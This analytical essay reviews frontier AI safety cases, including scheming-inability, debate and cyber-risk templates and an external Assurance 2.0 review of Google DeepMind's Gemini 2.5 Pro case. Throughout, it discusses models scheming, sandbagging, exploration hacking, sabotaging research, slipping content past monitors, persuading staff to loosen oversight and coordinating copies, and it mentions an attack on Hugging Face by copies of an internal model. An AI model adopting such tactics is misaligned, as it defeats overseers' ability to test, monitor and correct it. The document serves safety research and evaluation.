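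If these were 10%, 20% and 5% (invented figures), the result would be one in 1,000. The calculation doesn't require independence, because each probability is conditional on the earlier events. Balesni and colleagues use the formula to organise the argument and expect any actual numbers to be badly calibrated.

The scheming inability argument is meant to show that P(can scheme) is small. The developer tests whether the model, given a goal and a strong incentive, can work out that its overseers are an obstacle and then decide to play along, evade them or change the overseers' goals. The tests also distinguish between reasoning the model states openly, reasoning it disguises in its output, and reasoning it does entirely internally, where nobody can currently monitor it reliably.

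The harm inability argument is meant to show that the last probability is small. Even a scheming model would be harmless if it couldn't do enough damage with no safeguards in place. Besides the usual tests of dangerous abilities, Balesni and colleagues would test whether a model can sabotage AI systems, falsify research and manipulate powerful people.

Both arguments assume that the developer has identified every relevant ability, that the tests cover them all, that the tests are realistic, and that the model performed near its best. The main proposal for preventing sandbagging is to train the model on examples of good performance before testing it. This can fail even if the model doesn't resist. For example, if a model could solve hard physics problems by simulation but all the examples use algebra, the training pushes it towards algebra, and the test misses what it could have done by simulation.

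A developer might instead argue that the model isn't capable of sandbagging, but Balesni and colleagues point out that this argument is circular when the test measures the abilities that sandbagging requires. Harm inability has a related weakness. The last probability in the formula is about a model that schemes, and such a model has a reason to hide its abilities in a test, so the developer can learn little about it from an honest model's low score.

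Balesni and colleagues also assume that a model unable to scheme won't cause this kind of harm. Someone could break this assumption by secretly training the model to insert security flaws into code, so the developer must also protect the training data. They conclude that many of their assumptions have not yet been confidently satisfied.

### The debate sketch

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) has a harder task because it starts with a model that could do serious harm and argues that it won't. The model works as an AI researcher inside the company that built it. It runs for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection, does work that would take a person a week or two, and hands over a paper. Staff then reset the data centre. The main worry is that the model will sabotage research by reporting false results.

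The company trains the agent through debate. One model breaks its answer into smaller claims, another assigns each a probability, and a program that imitates human judges helps decide the rewards. The hope is that honesty is the best strategy for both debaters, so training leads them towards it. The top claim, that the agent won't cause unacceptable outcomes, then depends on four others:

1. Training has brought both debaters close to their best possible play.
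2. When they play that well, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. Further training during use keeps that share below a limit, ε.
4. At that error rate, the agent can't cause unacceptable outcomes.

The proposed evidence includes mathematical proofs and tests. A proof should show that debate gives nearly the same answers as an impossibly long process that explores every argument and counterargument. Trial debates would check the human judges. Buhl and colleagues also need evidence that the model hasn't engaged in exploration hacking, which means avoiding good strategies so that training won't reinforce them. They don't know how to get that evidence. They believe exploration hacking is the main way for training to fail, but this is "mostly a hunch", so they leave the evidence box for that claim blank.

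They record other doubts about debate itself. A debater might win by using a word in different senses in different parts of an argument, and judges might share a bias that nobody has noticed. In earlier experiments, debate improved judges' accuracy when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but the improvement hasn't carried over to debates where the debaters had little or no such advantage.

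The fourth claim depends partly on a calculation. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, one in 1,000 is bad on average, and convincing sabotage takes ten bad actions. If bad actions occur at random, about one run in nine million will contain ten or more. But an agent that behaves perfectly for nine runs and takes ten bad actions in the tenth has the same average error rate. Training during use might prevent this, but only if the judges recognise the bad actions. Buhl and colleagues mention a similar danger, that copies of the agent could coordinate across runs despite the resets. They say their argument isn't strong with current techniques.

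### How they differ from Assurance 2.0

The cyber template and the debate sketch both use CAE and cite Bloomfield and Netkachova's work on blocks. Goemans and colleagues also thank Bloomfield for his comments. The sketches therefore share much of their notation with Assurance 2.0, but Assurance 2.0 requires more from authors.

| | Cyber template | Scheming sketch | Debate sketch | Assurance 2.0 |
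|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top claim | No "unacceptable" cyber risk, without a figure | Unacceptable outcomes are unlikely, without a figure | No unacceptable outcomes at error rate ε, which has no value yet | A precise claim, with a reason to think it captures the vague one |
| System boundary | The model, tools an attacker might add, and monitoring after release | The model, including its use inside the company | The agent, its data centre and its overseers; a separate case for a chat version | The AI with the people, organisations and equipment around it |
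| Side-claims | At most steps, but three are unsupported assumptions | Written as lists of assumptions | At some steps | At almost every step, supported or marked as assumptions |
| How evidence enters | Test results support a claim about the test; elsewhere evidence sits directly under a broad claim | Test scores feed a judgement about ability | Proofs, tests and analysis, with some boxes blank | A claim about what the evidence is, then one about what it means |
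| Defeaters | Numbered; several left for a full case to answer | Mostly discussed as ways the assumptions could fail | Numbered; some answered, others open | Refuted, repaired or accepted as residual doubts |
| Assessed confidence | None | None | None, beyond a statement that the argument is weak | Logic, probability, challenge and residual doubt |
| Life cycle | The decision to deploy, and monitoring afterwards | Meant for the whole life, with evidence mainly from tests | Training and use | From early design onwards |

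The treatment of side-claims matters most, because a missing one can hide a gap in the argument. Goemans and colleagues need a side-claim that conventional and novel attacks together cover every attack. They offer no evidence for it because they treat the two categories as logical opposites. But their glossary defines conventional attacks as using techniques that are well understood and currently observed, and novel attacks as using methods that are currently unknown. An attack that experts have described but nobody carries out, perhaps because it takes too much work, fits neither definition. A model that could do that work with little effort could make the attack a real threat, and the template would not cover it.

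Buhl and colleagues allow a step to omit a side-claim if its subclaims imply the parent claim or could be reworded to do so. Under Assurance 2.0, the safety case's author has to do the rewording, which often reveals the missing condition.

### One step of the cyber template, rewritten

The template's claim about novel attacks shows what the extra work achieves. Goemans and colleagues support it directly with evidence that the developer monitors for new attacks, has a policy for revising the safety case, and has an emergency procedure for taking the model offline. They record two defeaters: harm could happen faster than anyone can respond, and a company has strong incentives not to withdraw its product.

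Here is the same step in Assurance 2.0 blocks, with invented figures and test results.

| Block | Claim | What supports it | Side-claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concretion | The model poses no unacceptable risk of novel attacks | No novel attack that depends on the model does more than £10 million of damage | Damage up to £10 million is acceptable |
| Calculation | No such attack does more than £10 million of damage | A: the developer notices any such attack within 48 hours. B: it cuts off access within 12 hours of noticing. C: no such attack does more than £10 million of damage in 60 hours | Cutting off access ends the damage |
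| Substitution | A | Staff noticed all 20 simulated attacks within 48 hours | Real novel attacks are no harder to notice |
| Substitution | B | Staff cut off access within 12 hours in all ten drills | Managers would do the same when it cost them customers |
| Evidence incorporation (twice) | The two measured claims about simulations and drills | The logs | The logs are genuine and complete |
| None | C | Nothing | |

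The defeater about incentives now applies specifically to the side-claim about managers. An emergency procedure alone would support only the measured claim that the company has written one, so the developer also needs the drills. The revision policy is no longer part of the argument because it helps keep the case up to date but doesn't limit the damage from an attack.

The side-claim that cutting off access ends the damage is also doubtful. An attacker may already have malicious code the model wrote, and a developer that has published the model's weights can't cut off access.

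Claim C is the most serious problem. The defeater about speed applies to it directly, and it is hard to estimate how much damage an attack would do in 60 hours when its method is unknown. Under Assurance 2.0, C is unsupported, and so is every claim that depends on it, including the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The developer would have to find evidence for C, change the system or openly accept the doubt. The original diagram contains the same doubt but doesn't show that the top claim depends on resolving it.

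### The York critique

Feakins and colleagues single out the same claim about novel attacks because it rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between. Their objection is right about that claim but doesn't apply to the whole template. For test results, Goemans and colleagues first state what the model scored, then use side-claims to argue what the score means. This resembles the separation of measured and useful claims in Assurance 2.0.

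Feakins and colleagues' broader complaint is that the frontier AI literature mostly justifies a deployment after the developer has built the model, by showing that testers found nothing wrong. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that tests such as firing birds at it are only one part of the argument. They want an AI safety case to begin before training and to explain, for example, why the developer chose one design over another or removed certain data.

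The attack on Hugging Face, mostly by copies of an internal model under test, is a strong argument for starting a safety case early, because a case written for a public release would have come too late. Balesni and colleagues had already warned that unacceptable outcomes could happen before deployment. The criticism that a case starts too late fits the cyber template best, since its stated focus is deployment decisions, and fits the debate sketch poorly, because half of that argument is about training.

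The comparison with engines has limits too. Engineers can often calculate how a thicker blade will behave, but a developer that removes dangerous material from the training data still has to test the model to find out what it learned, even if it has a record of careful decisions.

Feakins and colleagues also find too little hazard analysis over the life of the system. In safety engineering, a team identifies what could cause harm, removes the hazard if possible, reduces the risk if not, and records who accepts the remaining risk. The team keeps a hazard log and revisits it as the system changes. The cyber template's risk models cover some of this, and Goemans and colleagues suggest using standard hazard analysis to check the division into risks. But they don't describe a log kept from the design stage until the developer retires the model.

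### The alternative case study

Feakins and colleagues sketch their own case in Goal Structuring Notation, with the top goal that a frontier AI system doesn't lead to catastrophic impact in its operational context. They divide this goal between two hazardous events. One is output that helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other is deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's goals. For each event, they argue that the developer has sufficient controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

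For weapons, the developer filters the training data, trains the model to refuse, checks users' identities and monitors outputs. For deceptive alignment, the evidence includes training methods that make the model's stated reasoning more faithful, studies of its internal activity and monitoring by another model. The suggested training methods include debate, as Buhl and colleagues describe it.

This structure makes it easy to see any stage at which the developer has done nothing. Otherwise, the case is no more complete than the sketches it criticises. Its results are placeholders, such as an "X%" fall in harmful outputs compared with earlier models. Even a real figure would show only an improvement, and assurance requires an upper limit on failures. The case also has to show that its controls don't all miss the same requests.

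Feakins and colleagues illustrate residual risk with work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced scheming in tests from over 10% to under 1%. They suggest that the developer might accept the remaining risk, but that would be premature if the drop is partly due to the models' greater situational awareness.

### Are the critics asking too much of a sketch?

One could reply to the York group that the documents are meant to be sketches. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), of which Buhl was also the first author, includes a short inability sketch and expressly doesn't claim that such a case would be sufficient or sound. Goemans and colleagues call their template a proof of concept. This is a fair answer to complaints about missing evidence, but a weaker one to complaints about structure, because a template is meant to give developers a structure to copy.

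Another reply is that the hazards are new, but a hazard log doesn't require anyone to know all the hazards at the start. Goemans and colleagues say the older literature offers a basic method but may not transfer well to frontier AI. Feakins and colleagues concede that it is unclear which hazardous events a developer should list, and that many quantitative methods will work poorly. New hazards are a reason to keep revisiting the log, which a case written once for a release doesn't encourage.

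In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argues that asking researchers to show why a model is safe would make them think less clearly about its dangers. He also expects that a company unable to make a good safety case would very likely carry on anyway, and would press its staff to write something that made the company look good. He would rather have companies publish risk reports, which collect the strongest evidence for and against danger, including incidents, broken commitments and employees' opinions. Outside experts with no financial ties to the company would review each report and anything the company had removed from it.

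Greenblatt considers the objection that this is too lenient on developers. If a company must prove safety, missing evidence counts against it, but in a risk report missing evidence may look like an absence of danger. He agrees that the burden of proof belongs to developers, and thinks they should plausibly try to write a safety case and include it in the risk report, where others can criticise it. Feakins and colleagues think he is echoing, intentionally or not, long-standing debates among safety engineers.

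They are partly right. His worry about how researchers think is the same one that led Haddon-Cave to propose risk cases and Bloomfield and Rushby to require defeaters. But if managers have already decided to release a model, a well-documented, unresolved defeater may change nothing unless a regulator, customer or outside reviewer can act on it.

### What developers do now

Companies have begun to write about real models as well as hypothetical ones. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, quotes a commitment to "develop an affirmative case" that identifies the main risks from misaligned models and explains how the company has reduced them. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Sam Bowman of Anthropic says his team had worked on such cases for more than two years and had prepared detailed ones for imaginary future models. He says that working with a current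 model changed their focus dramatically, because they had to establish exactly what security they had and what evidence they had about the model's internal workings.

Anthropic's later documents are closer to what Greenblatt asked for. The commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the company's first risk report under its revised safety policy. The 104-page report is organised by catastrophic risk, and it informs decisions about releasing models but doesn't automatically determine them. The commentary also criticises the report for omitting some risks, and proposes a "Risks Not Considered" section in which Anthropic would explain each omission. In Assurance 2.0, this section would justify a side-claim that the list of risks is complete.

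OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. The framework's risk assessments cover released models and, in some cases, models OpenAI uses internally, where the concern is that they might evade oversight. Including internal use is a step towards the life-cycle view that the York researchers want. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework remains the basis of its approach and includes internal practices that go beyond the legal requirements.

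## What did reviewers find when they applied Assurance 2.0 to frontier AI?

Bloomfield and Rushby mostly demonstrate Assurance 2.0 on small examples of their own, but two teams have applied it to other people's arguments about frontier AI. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) works through part of the cyber template. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (April 2026) examines an argument that Google DeepMind published about a real model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Stephen Barrett led both teams at the AI Governance Taskforce of Arcadia Impact. Bloomfield and Rushby commented on the first study, and Bloomfield co-wrote the second, so neither is an independent trial of the method.

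### Seven days to take a model offline

The 2025 team expanded the template's claim that the model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. All the details are hypothetical, and the team doesn't present the result as a strong argument. One branch claims that the developer can detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. Three subclaims support this:

- monitoring detects all novel attacks within one day
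- staff revise the safety case within five days of a detection
- the developer takes the model offline within one day of the top claim becoming false

The side-claim is that these steps follow one another without delay. Otherwise the three periods could add up to more than a week.

The team attached a defeater to the evidence for the first subclaim. Attackers work hard to stay hidden, and even without AI they have launched novel attacks that went undetected for many weeks. The team cites the Pegasus spyware and the Stuxnet worm as examples. The team thinks the defeater would quite likely hold, and if the doubt is significant and nobody can reduce it, the case fails.

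The word "all" makes the subclaim especially hard to support, because a log of detected attacks leaves out any that monitoring missed.

To see what the method would require next, the team assumed that the doubt was minor, meaning that monitoring would catch every attack, though sometimes late. This assumption is generous because the subclaim is about how quickly monitoring works. Assurance 2.0 then requires the developer to assess the risk of accepting the doubt by estimating how likely a late detection is and how much harm the attack could do in the meantime. But nobody knows what the attack will be. Goemans and colleagues had proposed monitoring because nobody can test a model for unknown methods of attack, so the developer again needs the estimate that monitoring was supposed to replace. The team expects the same difficulty with other harms from frontier AI and suggests putting more emphasis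 on resilience.

Another branch contains the claim that no novel attack made with the model's help does more than $1 billion of damage in seven days. The support is that no past novel attack did that much damage in the seven days after its detection. The side-claim has to justify applying this record to attacks that use AI. The developer's seven days also include the time before anyone notices the attack, whereas the historical seven days start at detection. The historical record therefore omits damage done before detection, which could be most of the damage an attack does.

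### A panel of fifty copies

To estimate how likely defeaters were to hold, the team adapted the Delphi method, in which experts make separate estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. The team had neither the time nor the access to engage human experts, so it used 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, in roles such as macroeconomist and policy analyst. The panel answered in up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of its answers fell below ten percentage points. Members whose answers changed little between rounds got more weight in the final figure.

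The team first tried the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the human forecasters, meaning its probabilities more closely matched how often the events happened. But if 40% of the events happened, someone who answered "40%" to every question would be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell which events were more likely. The panel also tended to give less extreme probabilities than the human forecasters did.

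It then estimated the probability of eight defeaters from the original cyber template. Seven of the estimates were between 62% and 73%. The eighth was 19%, for the doubt that a model might scheme and get round the further training meant to bring out its abilities. Over ten repetitions, the standard deviation of each estimate was between four and seven percentage points.

The team values this repeatability because human assessors often disagree and their reasons can be hard to inspect. But fifty copies of one model may share the same mistake, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. The meaning of some percentages is also unclear. The panel gave 69% to the defeater "Serious attacks may stay undisclosed". Some attacks surely do, but the safety case is undermined only if enough of them do, and nobody had said how many that would be. Unlike a Metaculus question, this one may never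 get a definite answer. The team would still use human experts for now, possibly with help from models.

The team also proposed a score for deciding which doubts to investigate first, once any that threaten the logic of the argument are out of the way:

priority = (probability that the defeater holds + gain in confidence from refuting it) / effort

In its basic form, the score favours likely doubts over important ones. Suppose two doubts take equal effort to investigate. One is 90% likely to hold, but refuting it would raise confidence by only one percentage point. The other is 40% likely to hold, and refuting it would raise confidence by 40 points. The first scores higher, at 0.91 against 0.80. The team lets users weight the terms differently and recommends checking how much the weights affect the ranking.

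### How much evidence is enough?

The seven-day claim depends on seven judgements: how well the evidence supports each of the three subclaims, whether each of their three side-claims is true, and whether the steps follow without delay. The team gave each judgement a made-up confidence between 60% and 90%. Multiplying these gave 17% confidence in the seven-day claim, while adding up the doubts gave a guaranteed minimum of zero. To reach 95%, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each judgement, and a complete safety case has many more parts.

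The team used the two formulas that Bloomfield and Rushby later withdrew as general advice. The results are still a fair warning about arguments in which every part is necessary. But the low figures partly reflect how the team divided up the week, because the parts of this argument aren't all strictly necessary. For example, if staff revised the safety case in two days instead of five, monitoring could take four days and the developer would still meet the deadline.

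More fundamentally, the team found that Assurance 2.0 sets no thresholds. It doesn't specify how high a confirmation measure must be before a claim counts as true, how much overall confidence justifies releasing a system, or how to assess the risk from a residual doubt. The team presumes this is because the answers depend on the system and how dangerous it is. Aircraft and car makers can get some of these answers from industry standards, but frontier AI has no equivalent. Two companies could therefore follow the method carefully, agree about all the evidence and still make opposite decisions about release.

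As a partial remedy, the team suggests putting numbers in the top claim. "No unacceptable cyber risk" could become a claim that the probability of losses above a stated sum, or deaths above a stated number, is at most a stated percentage. Developers could then design the argument and the system to meet those limits, but someone would still have to choose the figures. The team concludes that the most realistic aim may be for developers and regulators to reach a detailed shared understanding of the risks and the work done to reduce them.

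### A checklist, and people who want the case to fail

The team's checklist for finding defeaters has 19 questions in four groups:

| Group | Example of what to check |
|---|---|
| Fallacious reasoning | Does "uplift" mean something stricter in the top claims than in the claims supporting them? |
| Uncertainty about the future | Could a sophisticated attacker have AI tools that nobody has disclosed? |
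| Completeness | Do the assumptions in this safety case conflict with those in another? |
| Cognitive biases | Did the team choose an unusually hard test because it expected the model to fail? |

Several of these questions have definite answers. An editor can check what "uplift" means in every claim, and an engineer can compare the chosen test with easier ones. The question about unknown unknowns has no definite answer, so the suggested response is to acknowledge the limits of the evidence and plan to monitor for surprises. A developer can do both without finding any new doubts.

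People using the checklist have to notice their own biases, which is difficult, so the team also wants outsiders to attack the case. It compares the developer to a defence lawyer, whose one-sidedness does no harm as long as a prosecutor argues the other side. In the team's proposed procedure, the people writing the case look for weaknesses first, then colleagues who weren't involved, then outside reviewers. The team cites a missile defence system in which external reviewers found a risk of accidental launch. But a court also has a judge, and if a developer decides for itself which criticisms to accept, the two sides' biases may not cancel out.

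### Google DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google DeepMind's safety case is an inability argument. As *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes it, the case aims to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by scheming. It depends on two abilities. Stealth is the ability to act without the overseers noticing. Situational awareness includes knowing facts about language models and one's own deployment, using those facts to achieve something, and looking for more of them. The argument has two premises:

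1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both stealth as good as that of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

If both premises are true, the model can't cause severe harm. For the first premise, Google DeepMind cites earlier papers and compares the model with an employee. It argues that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from doing severe harm inside a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. For the second premise, it cites five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

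The reviewers praise the case because it avoids the harder task of proving that the model's goals are good. They also call the tests thoughtful, commend Google DeepMind for publishing them, and find the case more open about its structure and weaknesses than most public justifications for releasing frontier models.

They nevertheless object to the "at least one" in the second premise. The guidance they follow discourages "or" arguments because a claim often needs both supports. Such an argument is logically valid here, provided the first premise is true. The reviewers' more important objection is that it may be false. A stealthy model with no situational awareness could get the information it needs from its instructions. A model with awareness but no stealth might persuade employees to relax their oversight. If either ability is enough for harm, Google DeepMind must show that the model lacks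 both:

| What severe harm requires | What Google DeepMind must show about the model |
|---|---|
| Stealth and awareness | It lacks at least one |
| Either of them | It lacks both |
| Neither of them | Something else, since these tests don't help |

Suppose, using invented figures, that an assessor is 80% confident that the model lacks stealth and 70% confident that it lacks awareness. If the two judgements are independent, confidence that it lacks at least one is 94%, but confidence that it lacks both is only 56%.

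### What was the case about?

Six people spent about a day a week for three months on the review, or around four person-months. Some had not worked on safety cases before. Each read the case alone and wrote down doubts. They then checked its scope and logic, assessed the evidence, worked out their own accounts of how the model could cause harm, and built counter-cases. Google DeepMind clarified what it meant by the top claim before the project and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the reviewers worked from public documents.

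The reviewers couldn't establish exactly what the case was claiming because it doesn't define "severe harm". Elsewhere, Google DeepMind had described such harm as incidents that significantly harm humanity, and had said that society should decide where the threshold lies. The reviewers argue that until society does, the company must say what scale of harm its case covers. They defined severe harm themselves as a single incident that causes more than $1 billion of losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. In Assurance 2.0, the company would have had to provide a definition in a concretion block.

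The top claim in the diagram, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", was also broader than the argument in the text, most of which covers only harm through scheming. The reviewers understood that the broader wording was deliberate and that the argument relied on human oversight to prevent other harm too. If so, the oversight needs much more support than it would in an argument about scheming alone.

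Google DeepMind also didn't provide a model of the system. The case doesn't specify whether it covers the language model alone or also its tools, memory, instructions and monitors. The reviewers drew their own diagram with eleven components and found that the tests had examined only one of them, the language model. Other components can make up for an ability that the model lacks. For example, by reading stored notes from earlier tasks, a model could learn things about its situation that it couldn't have worked out in a single test. The case is about "internal deployment", but the reviewers couldn't determine whether this meant within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

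The case was incomplete by the rules of Assurance 2.0. Several steps had no side-claims. The claim that the stealth tests measure what real scheming would take had evidence attached directly to it, with no argument that the evidence supports it. The reviewers list 20 defeaters, ten of which they say Google DeepMind had already noted. Google DeepMind considered its own defeaters important but expected the case to hold in the near future. It didn't estimate the risks they posed or explain why those risks were acceptable.

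Whether this is a serious failing depends on what Google DeepMind used the case for. The official description of Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case, but the reviewers couldn't tell whether the case had influenced the decision to deploy the model or was only research. They judged it by the standards for a deployment decision, but a research paper doesn't need a hazard log or a detailed account of who inside the company will use the model. The reviewers also acknowledge that the company may have had such documents without publishing them.

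### Does severe harm need stealth?

The reviewers looked for counterexamples to the claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. CrowdStrike's faulty update of 19 July 2024 crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after installing faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. In both cases, a single change got past the usual controls without exceptional stealth and reached a system that could do great damage.

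Knight Capital's loss is less than half the $1 billion threshold in the reviewers' own definition, and they report no deaths or injuries. By their standard it is a near miss, so their argument depends mostly on CrowdStrike.

CrowdStrike's update is a clear counterexample to the claim as Google DeepMind worded it, because people under ordinary oversight did cause severe harm. It is weaker evidence about scheming, because it was an accident. Oversight might let an occasional honest mistake through and still catch someone who keeps trying to do damage. The example applies to scheming only if a model could deliberately make a change like CrowdStrike's and reviewers would be no more likely to catch it. This is plausible, since a saboteur who needs only one bad update doesn't have to stay hidden for long. But the model would have to know which change would do the damage, and that may take considerable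 skill.

An appendix to the review also mentions Société Générale, the French bank where a trader deliberately hid his positions. This may be the most relevant of the three examples to the narrower claim about scheming, but the reviewers say little about it. They would need to show that hiding the positions took less skill than the premise requires.

The reviewers recommend changing the argument so that the model must lack both stealth and awareness, but this would not address all the counterexamples. It would deal with a model that has only one of the abilities, but not with a coding assistant that has neither and writes a disastrous update by mistake. Google DeepMind could exclude such accidents by narrowing the top claim to scheming, as the reviewers also suggest, but it would then need a separate argument about accidents.

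The reviewers also found that the papers cited for the first premise support the idea that situational awareness matters for safety and comes in degrees, but don't establish that a "basic" level is the minimum needed for severe harm. One of the papers also discusses alignment failures that need no situational awareness. The reviewers call the comparison with employees an intuitive analogy. The diagram cites "threat modelling and examples" to support it, but they found only a short paragraph of assertion.

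### What the tests were worth

The reviewers weighed the tests by asking whether the results would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false, which is the question behind confirmation measures. They chose from five grades, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. They gave no numbers in the main text because the probabilities would have been too subjective, the tests overlapped, and the main dispute was about whether the tests measured the right thing.

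| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tests measure the ability that matters | Moderate | Weak |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on the tests | Moderate | Moderate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability in real use | Weak | Weak |

The last two rows correspond to the distinction in Assurance 2.0 between a measured claim and a useful one. Google DeepMind had reasonable evidence about how the model performed on its tests, but much less about how it would behave in real use, with tools, memory and people to interact with.

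The reviewers thought that two of the five tests provided most of the evidence about stealth. In one, the model had to cover its tracks, and in the other it had to phrase forbidden content so that a monitor wouldn't detect it. A third involved breaking rules over a long task, which a model could fail because it plans badly, even if it is good at stealth. The reviewers thought the remaining two provided little evidence about stealth. One of them measured whether a model could steer people towards bad decisions, which depends as much on persuasion as on stealth.

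The reviewers concluded that the eleven tests of awareness amounted to about three different tests. In nine of them, the model had to realise that it couldn't finish a task without editing a configuration file. The other two involved repairing a broken tool and finding information in logs.

Counting similar tests as independent can overstate confidence. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model without situational awareness is twice as likely to fail each test as a model that has it. If all eleven tests are independent, failing them all gives a likelihood ratio of 2,048 and raises confidence that the model lacks awareness from 50% to over 99.9%. If the nine similar tests count as one, the ratio is only 8 and confidence rises to 89%.

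The two reviewers who graded the evidence found that grading made them examine it from different angles, but the grades themselves "were not directly useful". They still recommend grading if there is time. Their view of the grades makes sense, since Assurance 2.0 doesn't specify whether weak confirmation is enough for a given decision. Finding that nine tests were nearly the same is useful even without a grade, because it gives Google DeepMind something specific to fix.

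### Three counter-cases

The reviewers also built three counter-cases, in which they argue that Google DeepMind hasn't justified its claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm. They don't argue that the model will cause such harm.

The first counter-case is that the tests can't support the claim. Besides the overlap among tests, the reviewers object that Google DeepMind listed sandbagging as a limitation but didn't rule it out, so the model's poor results establish only a lower limit on its ability. The tests also record only what the model does, so they can't show whether a model that failed to edit the file didn't understand its situation or understood it and chose not to act.

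The reviewers also repeat Bloomfield and Rushby's argument that testing alone can't establish the very low failure rates needed in systems that could cause severe harm. This objection applies to any high-stakes inability case that relies on tests alone, even if the tests are much better. Google DeepMind could fix the overlap by writing new tests, but it would need a different kind of evidence to meet this objection.

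The second counter-case is about human oversight. The case leaves out who reviews the model's work, how quickly they can intervene and who may switch the model off. A model can produce more work than people can check, and many copies can make the same mistake at once. Google DeepMind had conceded that AI might act faster than people and that economic pressure might weaken oversight. In its own tests, models could influence people's decisions 35–56% of the time without detection. The reviewers add that if AI helps write the monitoring software, the overseers depend partly on the thing they are overseeing. Of the three counter-cases, this one weakens the argument most, because Google DeepMind's requirement for exceptional stealth depends on good oversight.

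The third counter-case is that Google DeepMind offers evidence only about the product. The reviewers also want evidence about how the organisation controls changes to the model, protects its tests from tampering, resists commercial pressure, and trains and supports its safety staff. The York researchers made a similar complaint about the wider literature. The gap in the published case is real, because test results for one version are weak evidence about the next unless somebody controls what changes in between. But the gap isn't evidence that Google lacks these controls, since a paper about a model's abilities might have no reason to describe them.

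The reviewers drew full diagrams for two of the counter-cases but left the diagrams out to save space. Readers can follow the objections but can't inspect the structure that is supposed to distinguish a counter-case from a list of criticisms.

### Did the reviewers need Assurance 2.0?

At the end of the project, the reviewers compared their findings with the doubts each had noted on first reading. Together, these doubts covered many of the points that the reviewers later developed in the structured review. The reviewers had also seen at once that the case was incomplete. Those with more experience of AI, testing and safety assurance spotted more.

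The reviewers had studied CAE and Assurance 2.0 the week before, so they may have noticed missing side-claims because they had just learned to look for them. This comparison therefore doesn't show that the method was unnecessary. To separate the effect of the method from that of experience, somebody would have to give the same case to an equally experienced team without that training.

Without such a comparison, one can only guess which findings needed the method. Any careful reader would probably ask what "severe harm" means, which part of Google would use the model, and whether the model might have sandbagged. Google DeepMind had thought of half the listed defeaters itself. A good academic referee would check whether the cited papers support the claims they are cited for, and might well notice that nine tests were similar.

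Assurance 2.0 probably helped most where the reviewers had to go through the argument step by step. They identified the premise that harm requires both abilities, treated it as a theory that needed its own justification, and searched for counterexamples. They also kept the claim about test results separate from the claim about real use. Google DeepMind deserves some of the credit, because it had already drawn its argument as a tree and put the premise about human oversight in its own box, which made the argument easier to review than an ordinary report would have been.

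The structure also had a drawback. The reviewers found four significant points in their early notes that they hadn't developed further. For example, the case treats the ability to scheme as all-or-nothing, although a model might have it in part. The case is also presented as an inability argument, but it relies on human oversight, which belongs to a control argument. Both points concern the basic form of the case, and the reviewers say they might have pursued them with more time.

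The reviewers never assessed confidence in the top claim, and they couldn't assess the residual risks either. Under Assurance 2.0, reviewers assess confidence only after the argument is sound and its defeaters are resolved, and a percentage attached to an unsound argument would have misled people. Neither team had a finished case for a frontier model, so neither study has tested whether the confidence assessment helps with one.

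### What outside reviewers can and can't do

The four person-months covered one round of criticism. The reviewers say that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents. Instead they spent time writing their own definition of severe harm and their own model of the system. Lack of access therefore accounted for much of the effort, though a full review with several rounds of replies could still take longer.

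Google DeepMind's paper came out in May 2025, and its argument was meant to cover the model's immediate successors for four months. The review is dated eleven months after the paper, so even if all its criticisms were right, they came too late to affect the use of the models that the case covered. A developer that wants outside review to influence a release would have to involve the reviewers while building the case. The developer also has less time than it may expect, because the abilities to plan and to understand other people's intentions make a model more useful as well as more capable of scheming. The reviewers want every case to state what evidence would show that it has expired.

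The published review doesn't include a reply from Google DeepMind. The reviewers thank the company for publishing its safety case and worry that criticism might discourage others from doing the same. They write that the gaps "reflect the current state of the field" and aren't peculiar to Google DeepMind. They recommend that the organisation sign its safety case as the author, so that criticism falls on the body responsible for the decision and not on individual employees. When a company can't publish a piece of evidence, they want it to say that the evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and show it to trusted reviewers.

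The closest work the reviewers know of is by METR, which reviewed Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report in October 2025 and its report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. These were risk reports rather than a safety case in the Assurance 2.0 style. The reviewers also say that, unlike METR, they had only limited contact with the developer and aimed to recommend how such reviews should work. A reviewer with more access can ask which tools a model has or who checks its work instead of guessing. But the developer may set the terms of that access, as happened when METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face. The team that examined Gemini's safety case set its own scope, but no one was obliged to answer its questions.
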